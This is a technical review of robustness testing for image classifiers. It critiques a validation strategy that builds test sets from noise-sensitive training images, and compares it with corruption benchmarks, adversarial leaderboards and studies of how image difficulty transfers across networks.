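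Two pictures can both have adversarial examples nearby even though the network classifies 99% of the possible neighbors correctly around the first and only 1% around the second. Both pictures fail a standard adversarial test, but random noise would almost never cause an error on the first and would almost always cause one on the second.

Han and colleagues also found that ordinary networks resist noise much better for some classes than for others. Overall clean accuracy doesn't show this, and neither does the overall error on a noise-selected set, because both average over the classes. A network that fails on nearly all the noisy cat images and hardly any of the truck images could have the same overall error as one that does equally badly on both. Reporting the error for each class would show the difference and need no extra predictions.

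### Fragile conditions

To find the conditions that a network can't handle, *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models* applies each of its 15 corruptions to the selected images at five levels of severity, averages the network's error over the five levels and computes:

relative corruption error = error on the corrupted selected images / clean error on the held-out images

A value of 5 means that the error rate is five times the clean error rate. The six adversarial attacks are scored with a similar ratio. The procedure then classes each distortion as "robust" if the network still performs well on it and "non-robust" if performance drops substantially.

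The clearest example is AllConvNet, a convolutional network with a clean error of 6.1% on CIFAR-10. The last column below gives the approximate error rate, which is the relative error multiplied by 6.1%.

| Category | Corruption | Relative error | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Brightness | 0.47 | 3% |
| | Fog | 3.29 | 20% |
| | Snow | 5.00 | 31% |
| | Frost | 6.82 | 42% |
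| Digital | Elastic distortion | 3.09 | 19% |
| | JPEG compression | 3.85 | 23% |
| | Pixelation | 4.53 | 28% |
| | Contrast | 6.04 | 37% |
| Blur | Defocus | 3.96 | 24% |
| | Motion | 5.00 | 31% |
| | Zoom | 5.50 | 34% |
| | Glass | 10.29 | 63% |
| Noise | Impulse | 9.71 | 59% |
| | Shot | 10.47 | 64% |
| | Gaussian | 12.52 | 76% |

A network that gets 94% of clean images right gets about three quarters of these images wrong under Gaussian noise, but only a fifth wrong under fog. Even corruptions with similar names differ, with glass blur causing more than twice as many errors as defocus blur. The four worst corruptions all scramble individual pixels, while fog and defocus blur change the picture more smoothly. (Glass blur swaps nearby pixels, so the picture looks as if it were seen through frosted glass.)

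However, the selection probably exaggerates this pattern. Nuhu and colleagues chose these images because the network mislabeled them under random noise, so noise would be expected to hurt them most. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because Gaussian noise also brings AllConvNet's error to about 65% on ordinary test images. But the order of the corruptions might be different on a set chosen by rotating or blurring images, which Nuhu and colleagues don't report trying.

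Gaussian noise also remains a problem after training with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each image. An AllConvNet trained this way had an error rate of about 49% under Gaussian noise, 7.50 times its clean error of 6.5%.

### Sorting the conditions

Nuhu and colleagues don't specify how large a drop counts as substantial. In practice, they mark the worst corruption in each of the four categories, which for AllConvNet are frost, contrast, glass blur and Gaussian noise. This leaves out shot noise, which has an error rate of 64%, but includes contrast, which has one of 37%. Even a network that handled every kind of weather well would have one weather corruption marked.

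Taking one distortion from each category is a sensible way to choose a small, varied set for retraining, which is the group's next step, but it's less suitable as a diagnosis. The difference between the chosen distortion and the runner-up can also be tiny. For a ResNet-18 on the 100-class portion of ImageNet, the group selects defocus blur, with a relative error of 3.308, over glass blur, with 3.297, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points of error on 5,000 images.

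The sorting doesn't separate the attacks. All six fell into the non-robust group, so the paper leaves out their relative errors. This was predictable because, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out, every image is vulnerable in a fragile network with no adversarial accuracy, and ordinary training usually produces a network like that. Five of the six attacks are also variations on the fast gradient sign method, differing in whether they take one step or several, start from a random point, or build up momentum. The sixth, the universal adversarial perturbation, computes one pattern and adds it to every image.

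A developer would have learned more from a ranking than from the two groups. The paper does give results for distorted held-out images, on which AllConvNet's error ranged from 34% under the mildest attack to 86% under the universal perturbation. But these figures are hard to interpret. Projected gradient descent, which refines a separate perturbation for each image over many steps, caused an error of only 55%. At the same size, the best perturbation for each image must do at least as much damage as one pattern shared by all of them. So either the universal attack made larger changes or projected gradient descent stopped far short of the best it could do. The researchers say they used a software package's default settings, and differences between attacks may reflect those settings more than the network's weaknesses.

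### The trouble with relative error

AllConvNet's relative error of 0.47 on brightness compares errors on two different sets of images. The numerator is the error on distorted training images, which the network has already learned, and the denominator is the clean error on held-out images, which it hasn't seen. The ratio therefore doesn't show that changing the brightness removed half of the network's errors. If the network gets nearly all the selected images right before they are distorted, then an error of 3% afterward means the distortion caused errors, even though 3% is lower than the clean error of 6.1% on held-out images. The clean error on the selected images would be a better baseline, and measuring it takes one more pass through the network.

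The baseline doesn't affect the order of the corruptions for one network, because it divides every error by the same number, but it does affect comparisons between networks. On the ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, Swin V2 B (a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches) gets about 36% of images wrong, and ResNet-18 gets about 71% wrong. Swin V2 B still has the higher relative error, 4.98 compared with 3.82, because its clean error is 7.20% and ResNet-18's is 18.54%.

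Gaussian noise isn't a special case. Swin V2 B has the higher relative error on all 15 corruptions and the lower actual error on all 15. (If Nuhu and colleagues let each network select its own images, the two error rates also come from different pictures, which is another reason not to read too much into small gaps. These gaps aren't small.)

The relative error also has a ceiling of 100 divided by the clean error in percent, because no error rate can exceed 100%. AllConvNet's clean error on CIFAR-100 is 25.1%, so its relative error there can't go above 3.98. Under Gaussian noise, its relative error is much lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 (3.58 versus 12.52), even though its actual error rate is higher (90% versus 76%).

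Other researchers have measured the damage differently. The term "relative corruption error" goes back to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), where it means the corrupted error minus the clean error, divided by the same difference for AlexNet, an early deep network used as a fixed reference. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) only subtracts. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses the change in accuracy relative to clean accuracy. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of digital pathology images, does use the plain ratio, as Nuhu and colleagues do.

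Here is what three of these measures give for the two ImageNet networks under Gaussian noise:

| Measure | ResNet-18 | Swin V2 B | Which looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted error / clean error | 3.82 | 4.98 | ResNet-18 |
| Corrupted error − clean error | 52 points | 29 points | Swin V2 B |
| Share of clean accuracy lost | 64% | 31% | Swin V2 B |

Dividing by AlexNet's result would shrink or stretch both differences equally, so the 2018 measure would also favor the transformer.

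Subtracting clean error also introduces a bias, because a network that already gets many clean images wrong has less room to get worse and can therefore look robust. By the 2018 measure, robustness seemed to decline from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNet.

The plain ratio is still useful to a company that has enough staff to catch the errors a network makes on clean images. If the camera becomes noisy, the number of errors the staff face is multiplied by this ratio, which is larger for the transformer. A company that is still choosing between the two networks for a noisy camera should compare the 36% and the 71%.

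## How do these sets compare with adversarial and corruption benchmarks?

CIFAR-10-C is the usual public benchmark for common corruptions on small images. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made it by applying 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the 10,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, which gives 750,000 distorted images. They made ImageNet-C the same way from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Nuhu and colleagues took their corruptions and severity settings from these benchmarks, so their CIFAR-10 corruption set differs from CIFAR-10-C mainly in the original images.

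RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by how well they withstand attacks. It fixes the images and the largest allowed change, which is 8 steps per color value in its best-known CIFAR-10 ranking. A suite of attacks called AutoAttack then computes new perturbations for each network. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the suite. This accuracy is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors.

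| Test | Base images | Changes to the images | Same pictures for every network? | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C | All held-out images | 15 corruptions at five severities | Yes | Average error under those corruptions |
| RobustBench | Held-out images | Attacks within a size limit | Same images, new perturbations for each network | Accuracy against a suite of strong attacks |
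| Noise-selected set | The selecting model's most noise-sensitive training images | The same 15 corruptions, plus six attacks | Only for corruptions, and only if the networks share a selecting model | Error on images that were fragile to begin with |

A network's 30% error rate on frosted CIFAR-10-C images estimates how often it would mislabel new images with that kind of frost, but its error rate on a noise-selected set doesn't estimate how often it would mislabel new images.

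Noise-selected sets also make it awkward to compare networks. If each network has its own set, the error rates are measured on different images. If all the networks share a set selected using one of them, the test is unfair to that network because the images were chosen based on its mistakes.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

A noise-selected set starts from images that models misclassify under random noise, while RobustBench tests models against the worst change an attacker could make. For the simplest kind of classifier, the two approaches rank images in the same order.

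Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes, and a correctly labeled photograph lies at a distance *m* from it. A tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* to every color value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because sideways movement leaves the distance unchanged. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, however many color values the photograph has. The chance that a noisy copy crosses the boundary is therefore:

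P(flip) = Φ(−*m*/*s*)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. On a color scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of 0.5 and noise of 0.22, the chance is Φ(−2.27), or about 1%.

Yet the noise is far larger than the change an attacker would need. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so a typical noise draw has a length of 0.22 × √3,072, or about 12.2, which is 24 times the distance to the boundary. If the boundary depends equally on all the color values, an attacker can cross it by changing each one by 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps, while the noise changes them by 56 steps on average (as a root mean square). The noise usually fails to cross the boundary because nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. The part pointing toward or away from the boundary is typically only 0.22 long, less than half that distance.

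The chance of crossing falls quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin | Chance that one noisy copy crosses | Chance that none of 50 copies crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32% | Practically 0 |
| 0.22 | 16% | 0.02% |
| 0.50 | 1.2% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 0.03% | 98% |
| 1.00 | 0.0003% | 99.99% |

A bigger margin always means a smaller chance that noise crosses the decision boundary, so ranking images by noise sensitivity would match ranking them by the smallest successful attack if the number of draws were unlimited. With 50 draws, the two rankings agree only for the most fragile images. Images with margins of 0.75 and 1.00 would nearly always tie at zero, although the first is easier to attack.

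Real networks don't fit this picture exactly. With a single flat boundary, at least half of all noise moves a correctly labeled image away from the boundary or along it, so at most half of the image's noisy copies can be misclassified. Nuhu and colleagues describe a weak image as one whose neighbors are mostly misclassified, and their AllConvNet gets about 65% of ordinary test images wrong under Gaussian noise. The boundaries around those images must either curve or lie on several sides of them, as they can when there are ten classes.

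When boundaries curve, two images with the same margin can respond very differently to noise. If the boundary wraps around an image, many directions lead across it, so noise will often push the image across. If a thin spike of the wrong class extends toward the image, an attacker can hit the spike, but noise will almost always miss it.

### Noise and attacks on trained networks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound for a slightly different kind of noise. They draw points uniformly from a ball of radius δ around an image that lies at a distance ε from a flat boundary. With *n* color values, the chance that a point falls on the other side is at most:

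½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(*n*/2)

If the noise is a fixed number of times longer than the margin, this chance shrinks exponentially with the number of color values in the image. The earlier formula does not contain *n* because it fixes the noise per color value, so the total length of the noise grows with image size.

The group then tested trained networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network to distinguish each pair of classes, such as airplanes and cats. They attacked each correctly labeled image by moving it in the direction that most increased the network's error, and recorded the shortest step that changed the predicted label. For every image whose label changed, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations with lengths up to a chosen multiple of that step.

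| Maximum length of the noise, relative to the attack | Attackable training images flipped by at least one of 2,000 draws | Attackable held-out images flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.02% | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 41.19% | 40.57% |

These figures are medians over several pairs of classes. The attack worked on about 90% of the images. Noise had even less effect on full-size ImageNet photographs. Noise up to ten times the length of the attack changed the predicted class of 2.5% of the attackable images for a standard ResNet-50 and 1.4% for VGG-19.

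The 41% on CIFAR-10 is still much higher than a flat boundary would allow. At ten times the margin, the bound gives a chance of less than one in 10 million per draw, so 2,000 draws should flip an image about once in 5,000 tries. Curved boundaries could explain the difference, or the attack may not have found the shortest route. Sutton and colleagues note that their attack size is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were about 60% of the attack size, 2,000 draws would have a slightly better than even chance of flipping the image even with a flat boundary. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

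It does show how few attackable images a noise ranking would find. The group counts an image as sensitive if even one of 2,000 draws flips it. With 50 neighbors, an image that fails at exactly that rate would get a misprediction score of zero about 97% of the time.

Sutton and colleagues analyze a model in which the two classes touch. Most images then lie very close to the boundary, and the chance that noise changes a random image's predicted class stays roughly constant as the number of color values grows. A noise-selected set should therefore contain images with hardly any margin and leave out many that an attacker could cause to be misclassified with a slightly larger change.

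*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) tests networks on perturbations that lie between random noise and an adversarial attack. The method first finds a successful attack on an image. It then draws Gaussian noise, shifts it toward the attack by an amount κ, and rescales the result to the size of the attack. When κ is 0, the result is plain noise, and as κ grows, it approaches the attack. The image's "directional perturbation risk" is the share of 256 such draws that cause the network to mislabel it.

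Rossolini uses the fourth root of the number of color values as a reference value for κ, which is about 7 for CIFAR-10 and 19 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, perturbations at this setting are still about 82 degrees away from the attack, close to the 90 degrees typical of plain noise. For a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of total length 1.0, the results were:

| Attack | Images that the attack fooled | Average risk at the reference value |
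|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 63% | 23% |
| The same method with several steps and momentum | 99.7% | 31% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 100% | 11% |
| Rossolini's attack, in its least directional setting | 95% | 43% |

Projected gradient descent succeeded on every image, but it found narrow regions of failure that a small change of direction usually misses. The one-step method succeeded on fewer images, but the failure regions it found were broader. Rossolini's attack looks for these broader regions by averaging its calculations over many noisy points near the current perturbation. The second column is the most relevant to hostile attacks. The third is more relevant to a noisy camera, though its noise is biased toward the attack, as real sensor noise wouldn't be.

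Projected gradient descent also fooled this network on every image when it could change each color value by up to 8 steps. Nuhu and colleagues used the same kind of attack on AllConvNet and got an error of only 55%. The networks differ, but a gap this large supports the suspicion that their attack was much weaker than the worst case.

In a separate test on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random perturbations per image on a ResNet-50 and counted an image as broken if any of them caused a failure. Adversarial attacks of the same nominal size still broke many more images, and random search matched them only when the perturbations were large.

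Part of that gap may come from measuring the size of a perturbation by its largest change to any one color value. An attack can change every value by the maximum allowed. If Gaussian noise is rescaled so that its largest change just reaches that limit, most values change much less, typically by only about a quarter of the limit for a CIFAR-10 image. This doesn't apply to the results in the table above, where the noise and the attack have equal total length.

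The most relevant result for choosing test images comes from Rossolini, who ranked images by their risk under plain noise and under noise shifted toward an attack. The two rankings were similar for small shifts, still fairly similar at the reference value, and diverged quickly beyond it. This pattern held on both datasets and with both ways of measuring size. A set chosen by noise would therefore probably overlap with one chosen by attacks but miss some of its images. The size of the overlap is still unknown, because the comparison used an attack designed to resemble noise and didn't rank images by their actual margins.

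With only a slight shift toward the attack, the images at high risk were mostly those with low clean confidence, and confident predictions rarely changed. For rotations, however, Zhong and colleagues found that networks were often confident about fragile images. A simple confidence check may therefore work better for noise than for rotations, at least on held-out images.

### Are noise-selected images harder?

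Nuhu and colleagues claim that their selected training images, once distorted, challenge a network more than the held-out images in CIFAR-10-C do. Their main evidence is a chart of AllConvNet's error under each of the 15 corruptions. The selected images produced more errors under every corruption except brightness. For frost, the text gives an error of about 45% on the selected images, against less than 30% on CIFAR-10-C. (The paper's table of relative errors implies 41.6% for the selected images, which still leaves a gap of at least 11 points.)

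The paper doesn't show the same chart for the other networks, but its tables allow a comparison of averages. Multiplying each relative corruption error by the clean error and averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the following:

| Dataset | Network | Average error on selected training images | Average error on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AllConvNet | 36.8% | 31.6% |
| | DenseNet | 37.3% | 29.1% |
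| | Wide residual network | 30.8% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | AllConvNet | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| | DenseNet | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| | Wide residual network | 62.0% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ResNet-18 | 56.9% | 57.0% |
| | Swin V2 B | 30.1% | 30.1% |

DenseNet is a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers directly. The selected images were harder in five of the eight cases. For AllConvNet on CIFAR-100, they were easier by about 4 points. Nuhu and colleagues report the same trend across all their networks and datasets, "especially" for the most damaging corruptions. That could be true of individual corruptions, but the trend doesn't hold for the averages.

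The ImageNet rows look suspicious because the two averages are so close. Before rounding, they differ by about 0.04 points for ResNet-18 and 0.002 points for Swin V2 B. Two random samples of 5,000 images would usually differ by a few tenths of a point, and one of these sets is supposed to contain the most fragile images in the training data.

The brightness results support the same conclusion. On both CIFAR datasets, every network made fewer errors on brightened training images than on clean held-out ones, but on ImageNet, both networks made about 1.7 times as many errors on the brightened images. One explanation is that results from the same images ended up in both tables. If so, the ImageNet comparison contains no information about selection. Someone with the group's code and trained networks could quickly check whether this happened.

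The selected images do seem harder, at least for CIFAR-10, but a harder test isn't necessarily more informative. Nuhu and colleagues describe an error below 30% as typically acceptable. By that limit, AllConvNet passes on frost with CIFAR-10-C and fails with the selected images, though only the images have changed. Suppose the network mislabeled 28% of all the frosted training images and 41.6% of the most sensitive fifth. It would then have mislabeled about 24.6% of the rest. Almost any network would have a higher error on its worst fifth of images, so a limit meant for average images can't simply be applied to a selected set.

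The paper also gives error rates under two corruptions for both ordinary and selected images, which allows a rough check of whether selecting by noise inflates errors under noise more than errors under other corruptions. AllConvNet's error under Gaussian noise rises from about 65% on ordinary test images to 76% on selected ones. Its error under frost rises from just under 30%, or less, to 41.6%.

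Both increases are at least 11 points, about twice the average for all 15 corruptions. A network that already gets 65% wrong has less room to get worse, so comparing the odds of error (errors divided by correct answers) is fairer. The odds rise by a factor of about 1.7 for noise and at least that much for frost, so selection doesn't seem to have hurt the network much more under noise than under frost. Two corruptions and one network are too few to rule out a bias, especially since two of the starting figures are approximate.

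### The advantage of familiar images

Brightness is probably the exception in the chart because AllConvNet had trained on the selected images. Even after brightening, its error on them is lower than its error on clean held-out images. The difference is bigger on CIFAR-100, where the wide residual network mislabels 6.4% of the brightened training images and 27.9% of the clean held-out ones.

Selecting fragile images therefore raises the error, while using familiar images lowers it. On CIFAR-100, the networks have much more trouble with new images, so familiarity can prevent more errors. This may be why AllConvNet had a lower error rate on the selected CIFAR-100 images than on the held-out ones.

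Having trained on an image seems to help a network less when the distortion is strong. The wide residual network that Wang and colleagues trained without noise did only 2.4 points better on noisy training images than on noisy test images. Sutton and colleagues found that noise flipped the network's labels for training and held-out images at nearly the same rate, though they counted only images that the network had labeled correctly and that the attack could make it mislabel.

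If so, training images exaggerate the contrast between mild and severe corruptions. On the selected images, AllConvNet's error under Gaussian noise is 27 times its error under brightness changes. On held-out images, its error is about 65% under Gaussian noise and probably at least 6.1%, the clean error, under brightness changes, so the ratio would be at most about 11. The order of the two corruptions stays the same, but a developer looking at the selected set might think the network handles brightness changes better than it does.

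Separating the two effects requires four sets of images. These are the average errors that the paper provides for AllConvNet on CIFAR-10:

| | Random or complete set | Most noise-sensitive images |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 31.6% | Not reported |
| Training images | Not reported | 36.8% |

The most important missing control is a random sample of 10,000 training images, balanced by class and distorted in the same way. Comparing it with the selected images would show the effect of selection, and comparing it with CIFAR-10-C would show the effect of having trained on the images. Leaving out this control could make the group's method look less effective than it is. If the random training images had an average error of 28%, for example, selection would have added almost 9 points, instead of the 5 in the comparison with CIFAR-10-C.

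The other missing test would use the held-out images that are most sensitive to noise. If those images exposed the same weaknesses, a developer who already has a held-out set would have little reason to test on training data. The most sensitive fifth of CIFAR-10's 10,000 held-out images would contain 2,000, enough to estimate an error rate to within about 2 points.

Neither control requires training another network. The random sample needs 750,000 predictions, which would take less than a minute at the speed Zhong and colleagues measured, plus the time to apply the corruptions.

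### Testing on every held-out image

Robustness scores depend heavily on which images are in the test. Sutton and colleagues found that the smallest successful attack on training images had an average length of 1.25 (standard deviation 0.92) for the network that separates airplanes from automobiles, but an average of only 0.40 for the network that separates cats from dogs. A test made mostly of cats and dogs would therefore make CIFAR-10 classifiers look more fragile than one made mostly of vehicles. Even within one pair of classes, a tester could get very different results by choosing images that are easy or hard to attack.

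One way to avoid that choice is to perturb every image in a held-out set. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* does this with patient records. Each noisy version of its validation set contains the same number of copies of every patient's record, so the proportions of healthy and sick patients and the mix of easy and difficult cases stay the same.

A tester can combine a model's scores on these versions by averaging them or, to favor models that stay accurate in bad conditions, by taking a low value such as the 25th percentile. But that percentile is taken over versions of the whole dataset, and a model's scores on these differ very little when there are many copies. With 200 patients and 10 copies of each, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across versions is at most about 1.1 points, so the 25th percentile would usually be less than a point below the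 average. A model that fails badly on 10 patients and does well on the other 190 could still score well.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also score a whole dataset. Their measure suggests an upper bound on a network's mean squared error for a given amount of noise, and the bound should hold with high probability. A tester can compute the measure from the network's outputs, without access to its weights. But like any single figure for a dataset, it doesn't identify the fragile inputs.

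A developer with a held-out set can use one batch of noisy copies to rank the images by sensitivity, and a fresh batch to measure the average error on the whole set and on its most sensitive fifth. The average for the whole set estimates how the network would do on new images with that noise, and the average for the most sensitive fifth shows how much of the error is concentrated in a few images. Running the corruptions on both groups would then show whether testing on the sensitive images reveals anything that testing on the full set doesn't.

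## Do the findings transfer across architectures?

A photograph that one network mislabels under noise may still be labeled correctly by another. If the same images are fragile for every network, one developer could publish a noise-selected set that others could use. Otherwise, developers need to build a new set for each network.

A condition such as frost might be hard for every network or only for some designs, which is a separate question from whether networks share the same fragile photographs. Two networks could both do worst in frost but fail on different frosted photographs, or they could share fragile photographs while one does worst in frost and the other in fog.

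### The same images

The most direct evidence on images comes from Zhong and colleagues, who used rotated and shifted copies to compare each image's neighbor accuracy across their three networks. Neighbor accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two networks for 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, 76% in Fashion-MNIST and 81% in SVHN. They conclude that robustness seems to be "an intrinsic property of the data points" and not to vary across models.

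These percentages include images that are stable for every network. Suppose 60 of 100 images have a neighbor accuracy of 1 under both networks, 20 are fragile only for the first network, and 20 are fragile only for the second. Neighbor accuracy then changes little for 60% of the images, the same percentage as on CIFAR-10, but the two networks have no fragile images in common.

The group knew that very stable images could distort a comparison. In another analysis, it recalculated a correlation after excluding images with neighbor accuracy above 95%, but it didn't make the same exclusion for the 60%, 76% and 81% figures.

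The measure can also miss agreement between the networks. An image with a neighbor accuracy of 0.60 under VGG and 0.35 under the residual network counts as changed, even though it could be among the most fragile images for both. This matters on CIFAR-10, where the residual network generally does worse than VGG on altered copies.

Fashion-MNIST gives better evidence of transfer because fewer of its images are stable. The group's detection results imply that about 71% of the test images were weak for VGG, meaning their neighbor accuracy was below 0.75, so at most 29% were strong for both VGG and the residual network. But 76% of the images had similar neighbor accuracies under the two networks, so at least 47% had similar accuracies while being weak for one or both.

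Even this could happen without the networks agreeing about particular images. If most pictures of clothing fail at about the same tilt, their neighbor accuracies will be similar, and any two pictures will seem to match. The paper doesn't report a fair baseline, which would compare each image's score under one network with the score of a different, randomly chosen image under the other.

Its other evidence concerns the overall distribution. The group divided neighbor accuracy into 20 equal ranges, counted the images in each, and correlated the counts between networks. For the CIFAR-10 test images, the Spearman correlations were between 0.956 and 0.989. But these counts don't show which images are in each range, so two networks could have the same counts even if they placed different images in each range.

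The three networks are also fairly similar, since all are convolutional and the same group trained them on the same data. The comparison appears to use one trained network of each design, so it can't separate the effect of the design from that of the random starting weights.

If fragile images transfer across architectures, some existing testing methods will miss them. Zhong and colleagues point out that DeepXplore, which searches for inputs on which several networks disagree, can't find an image that makes all the networks fail.

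### How much changes when the same network is retrained

Retraining a network with the same design and data can change which examples are difficult for it. To measure this, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained a small residual network 40 times on CIFAR-10 in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. They computed several difficulty scores for each training image, such as its average loss during training or how often the network learned and then forgot it.

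Averaging each score over five runs still left a lot of variation. When the group split the images into easier and harder halves, two separate five-run averages put 5% to 20% of the images in different halves, depending on the score. Two random splits would differ on 50%. In a full ranking, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset. Most scores also varied more between runs for difficult images than for easy ones, which is a problem for a set made from the top of a ranking.

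The group then trained wider and deeper residual networks and narrower and shallower versions of VGG, with 20 runs of each. Many images changed in difficulty by more than the variation between runs could explain, and only a minority had scores that didn't depend on the model. The scores of eight images were enough to reliably tell a VGG from a residual network.

However, the scores mostly agreed on which images were difficult. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) also found high rank correlations on CIFAR-10 among six scores from three scoring methods and two models. Many individual images can still rank differently from one score to another when the overall rankings are similar.

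None of this directly measures noise sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues looked at scores computed during training and excluded those that require altering the images. Noise sensitivity may be more or less stable across networks than the scores they studied, and *When Do Curricula Work?* gives one reason not to assume it behaves like them. After 180 passes through the training data, a ResNet-18's loss on its training images no longer correlated with the other difficulty scores, perhaps because the network had memorized the images. A noise-selected set comes from a network at that late stage. Adding noise separates the memorized images again, but it may not rank them as the earlier scores would.

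### Images that resist attacks on several networks

Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, looked for unusually robust images instead of fragile ones. They downloaded a million photographs from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all labeled correctly. They attacked each one with projected gradient descent, allowing every color value to change by up to 1% of its range. Only 15,554 photographs, or 3.6%, kept the right label on all three networks.

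They attacked a sample of these robust photographs on the same three networks and on four others. The table shows each network's accuracy under attack:

| Network | Helped choose the images? | Changes up to 0.01 | Changes up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 100% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 99.8% | 43.9% |
| Inception-v3 | Yes | 87.2% | 64.5% |
| MnasNet | No | 57.9% | 23.6% |
| MobileNet | No | 55.4% | 23.2% |
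| VGG-16 | No | 54.3% | 26.3% |
| ShuffleNet | No | 41.3% | 16.6% |

On a comparison set of non-robust images, the weaker of these two attacks brought all seven networks down to 0%. So the robust images kept much of their advantage on networks that had no part in choosing them, but they kept far more of it on the networks that did. (The three selecting networks should all score 100% in the first column, since that is how the group chose the images. The paper doesn't explain why Inception-v3 scores less.)

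The attack in the last column is twice as strong as the one used for selection, and the three selecting networks still do much better than the others. They might just be more robust. The comparison set can't rule this out, because every network scored zero on it.

Some of what the networks share is visible in the photographs. A random forest that used only texture measurements, such as how much neighboring pixels differ in brightness, distinguished robust from non-robust images with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

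These results still provide little evidence about the most fragile images in the ranking, because an attack that succeeds on 96% of images can't be used to tell which of them would fail first under random noise. All seven networks are also convolutional.

### Examples that many algorithms get wrong

Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier compared a much wider range of models in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*. They used nine learning algorithms, including decision trees, nearest neighbors, naive Bayes and a simple neural network, to classify over 190,000 examples from 64 datasets, mostly tables of measurements or categories. Each algorithm classified only examples that it hadn't trained on. The paper calls an example's tendency to be misclassified its "instance hardness".

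All nine algorithms misclassified 2.3% of the examples, and at least half of the algorithms misclassified 17.5%. Another 38.3% caused no errors. The remaining examples, about 44%, caused errors for some algorithms but fewer than half.

Independent errors would rarely produce such agreement. If each algorithm misclassified a random 30% of the examples, all nine would misclassify only about one example in 50,000. But part of the agreement arises because some datasets are harder overall than others. In one dataset, on the age of abalone, average hardness was above 0.8, so all nine algorithms would misclassify many of its examples even if they were all equally hard.

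The study added no noise to the examples, so it measures errors on clean, unfamiliar data. Its results make it plausible that some images that are fragile for one model are also fragile for others, since an example that many different algorithms get wrong is probably close to several of their boundaries. They also suggest that the largest group may be examples whose difficulty depends on the model.

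### The same conditions

For corruptions, *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models* gives results for three convolutional networks on both CIFAR datasets, and for ResNet-18 and the transformer Swin V2 B on 100 ImageNet classes. These are the worst corruptions in each category:

| Dataset | Network | Weather | Digital | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | AllConvNet | Frost | Contrast | Glass | Gaussian |
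| | DenseNet | Frost | JPEG | Glass | Gaussian |
| | Wide residual network | Frost | JPEG | Glass | Gaussian |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ResNet-18 | Snow | Contrast | Defocus | Impulse |
| | Swin V2 B | Snow | Contrast | Glass | Shot |

Frost, glass blur and Gaussian noise are the worst in their categories for all six combinations of network and CIFAR dataset. The exception is the digital category, where the networks differ widely. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression gives AllConvNet an error of about 23%, compared with 42% for DenseNet and 37% for the wide residual network, but AllConvNet does worse than the other two on contrast. The same split appears on CIFAR-100, so it probably isn't due to a single training run.

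The two ImageNet networks have different worst corruptions in the blur and noise categories, but both differences depend on near-ties. For blur, ResNet-18 does worst under defocus blur and the transformer under glass blur, but ResNet-18 does only slightly better under glass blur. For noise, ResNet-18 does worst under impulse noise and the transformer under shot noise, but the transformer's error is less than 0.2 percentage points lower under impulse noise. With a slightly different sample of images, the two networks could have had the same worst corruption in every category.

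The full order of the 15 corruptions is more informative than the four winners. For each pair of networks, the Spearman correlation between their relative errors works out as follows:

| Dataset | Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AllConvNet and DenseNet | 0.85 |
| | AllConvNet and wide residual network | 0.82 |
| | DenseNet and wide residual network | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | AllConvNet and DenseNet | 0.91 |
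| | AllConvNet and wide residual network | 0.93 |
| | DenseNet and wide residual network | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ResNet-18 and Swin V2 B | 0.79 |

The transformer and the convolutional network agree almost as closely as AllConvNet does with the other two networks on CIFAR-10. Changing the dataset makes a bigger difference. The correlation between the wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet is only 0.43, although their designs are similar. JPEG compression is the fifth worst corruption for the wide residual network but the second mildest for ResNet-18. Nuhu and colleagues write that certain corruptions are consistently difficult across architectures and datasets, but their results support this much better for architectures than for datasets.

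The agreement may have little to do with the selected images, though. In the corruption benchmarks, level three of Gaussian noise doesn't necessarily damage an image as much as level three of brightness. If one corruption destroys more of the picture than another, every network will do worse on it, whichever images the tester uses. The ImageNet results may not come from selected images at all, since their averages closely match those for held-out images.

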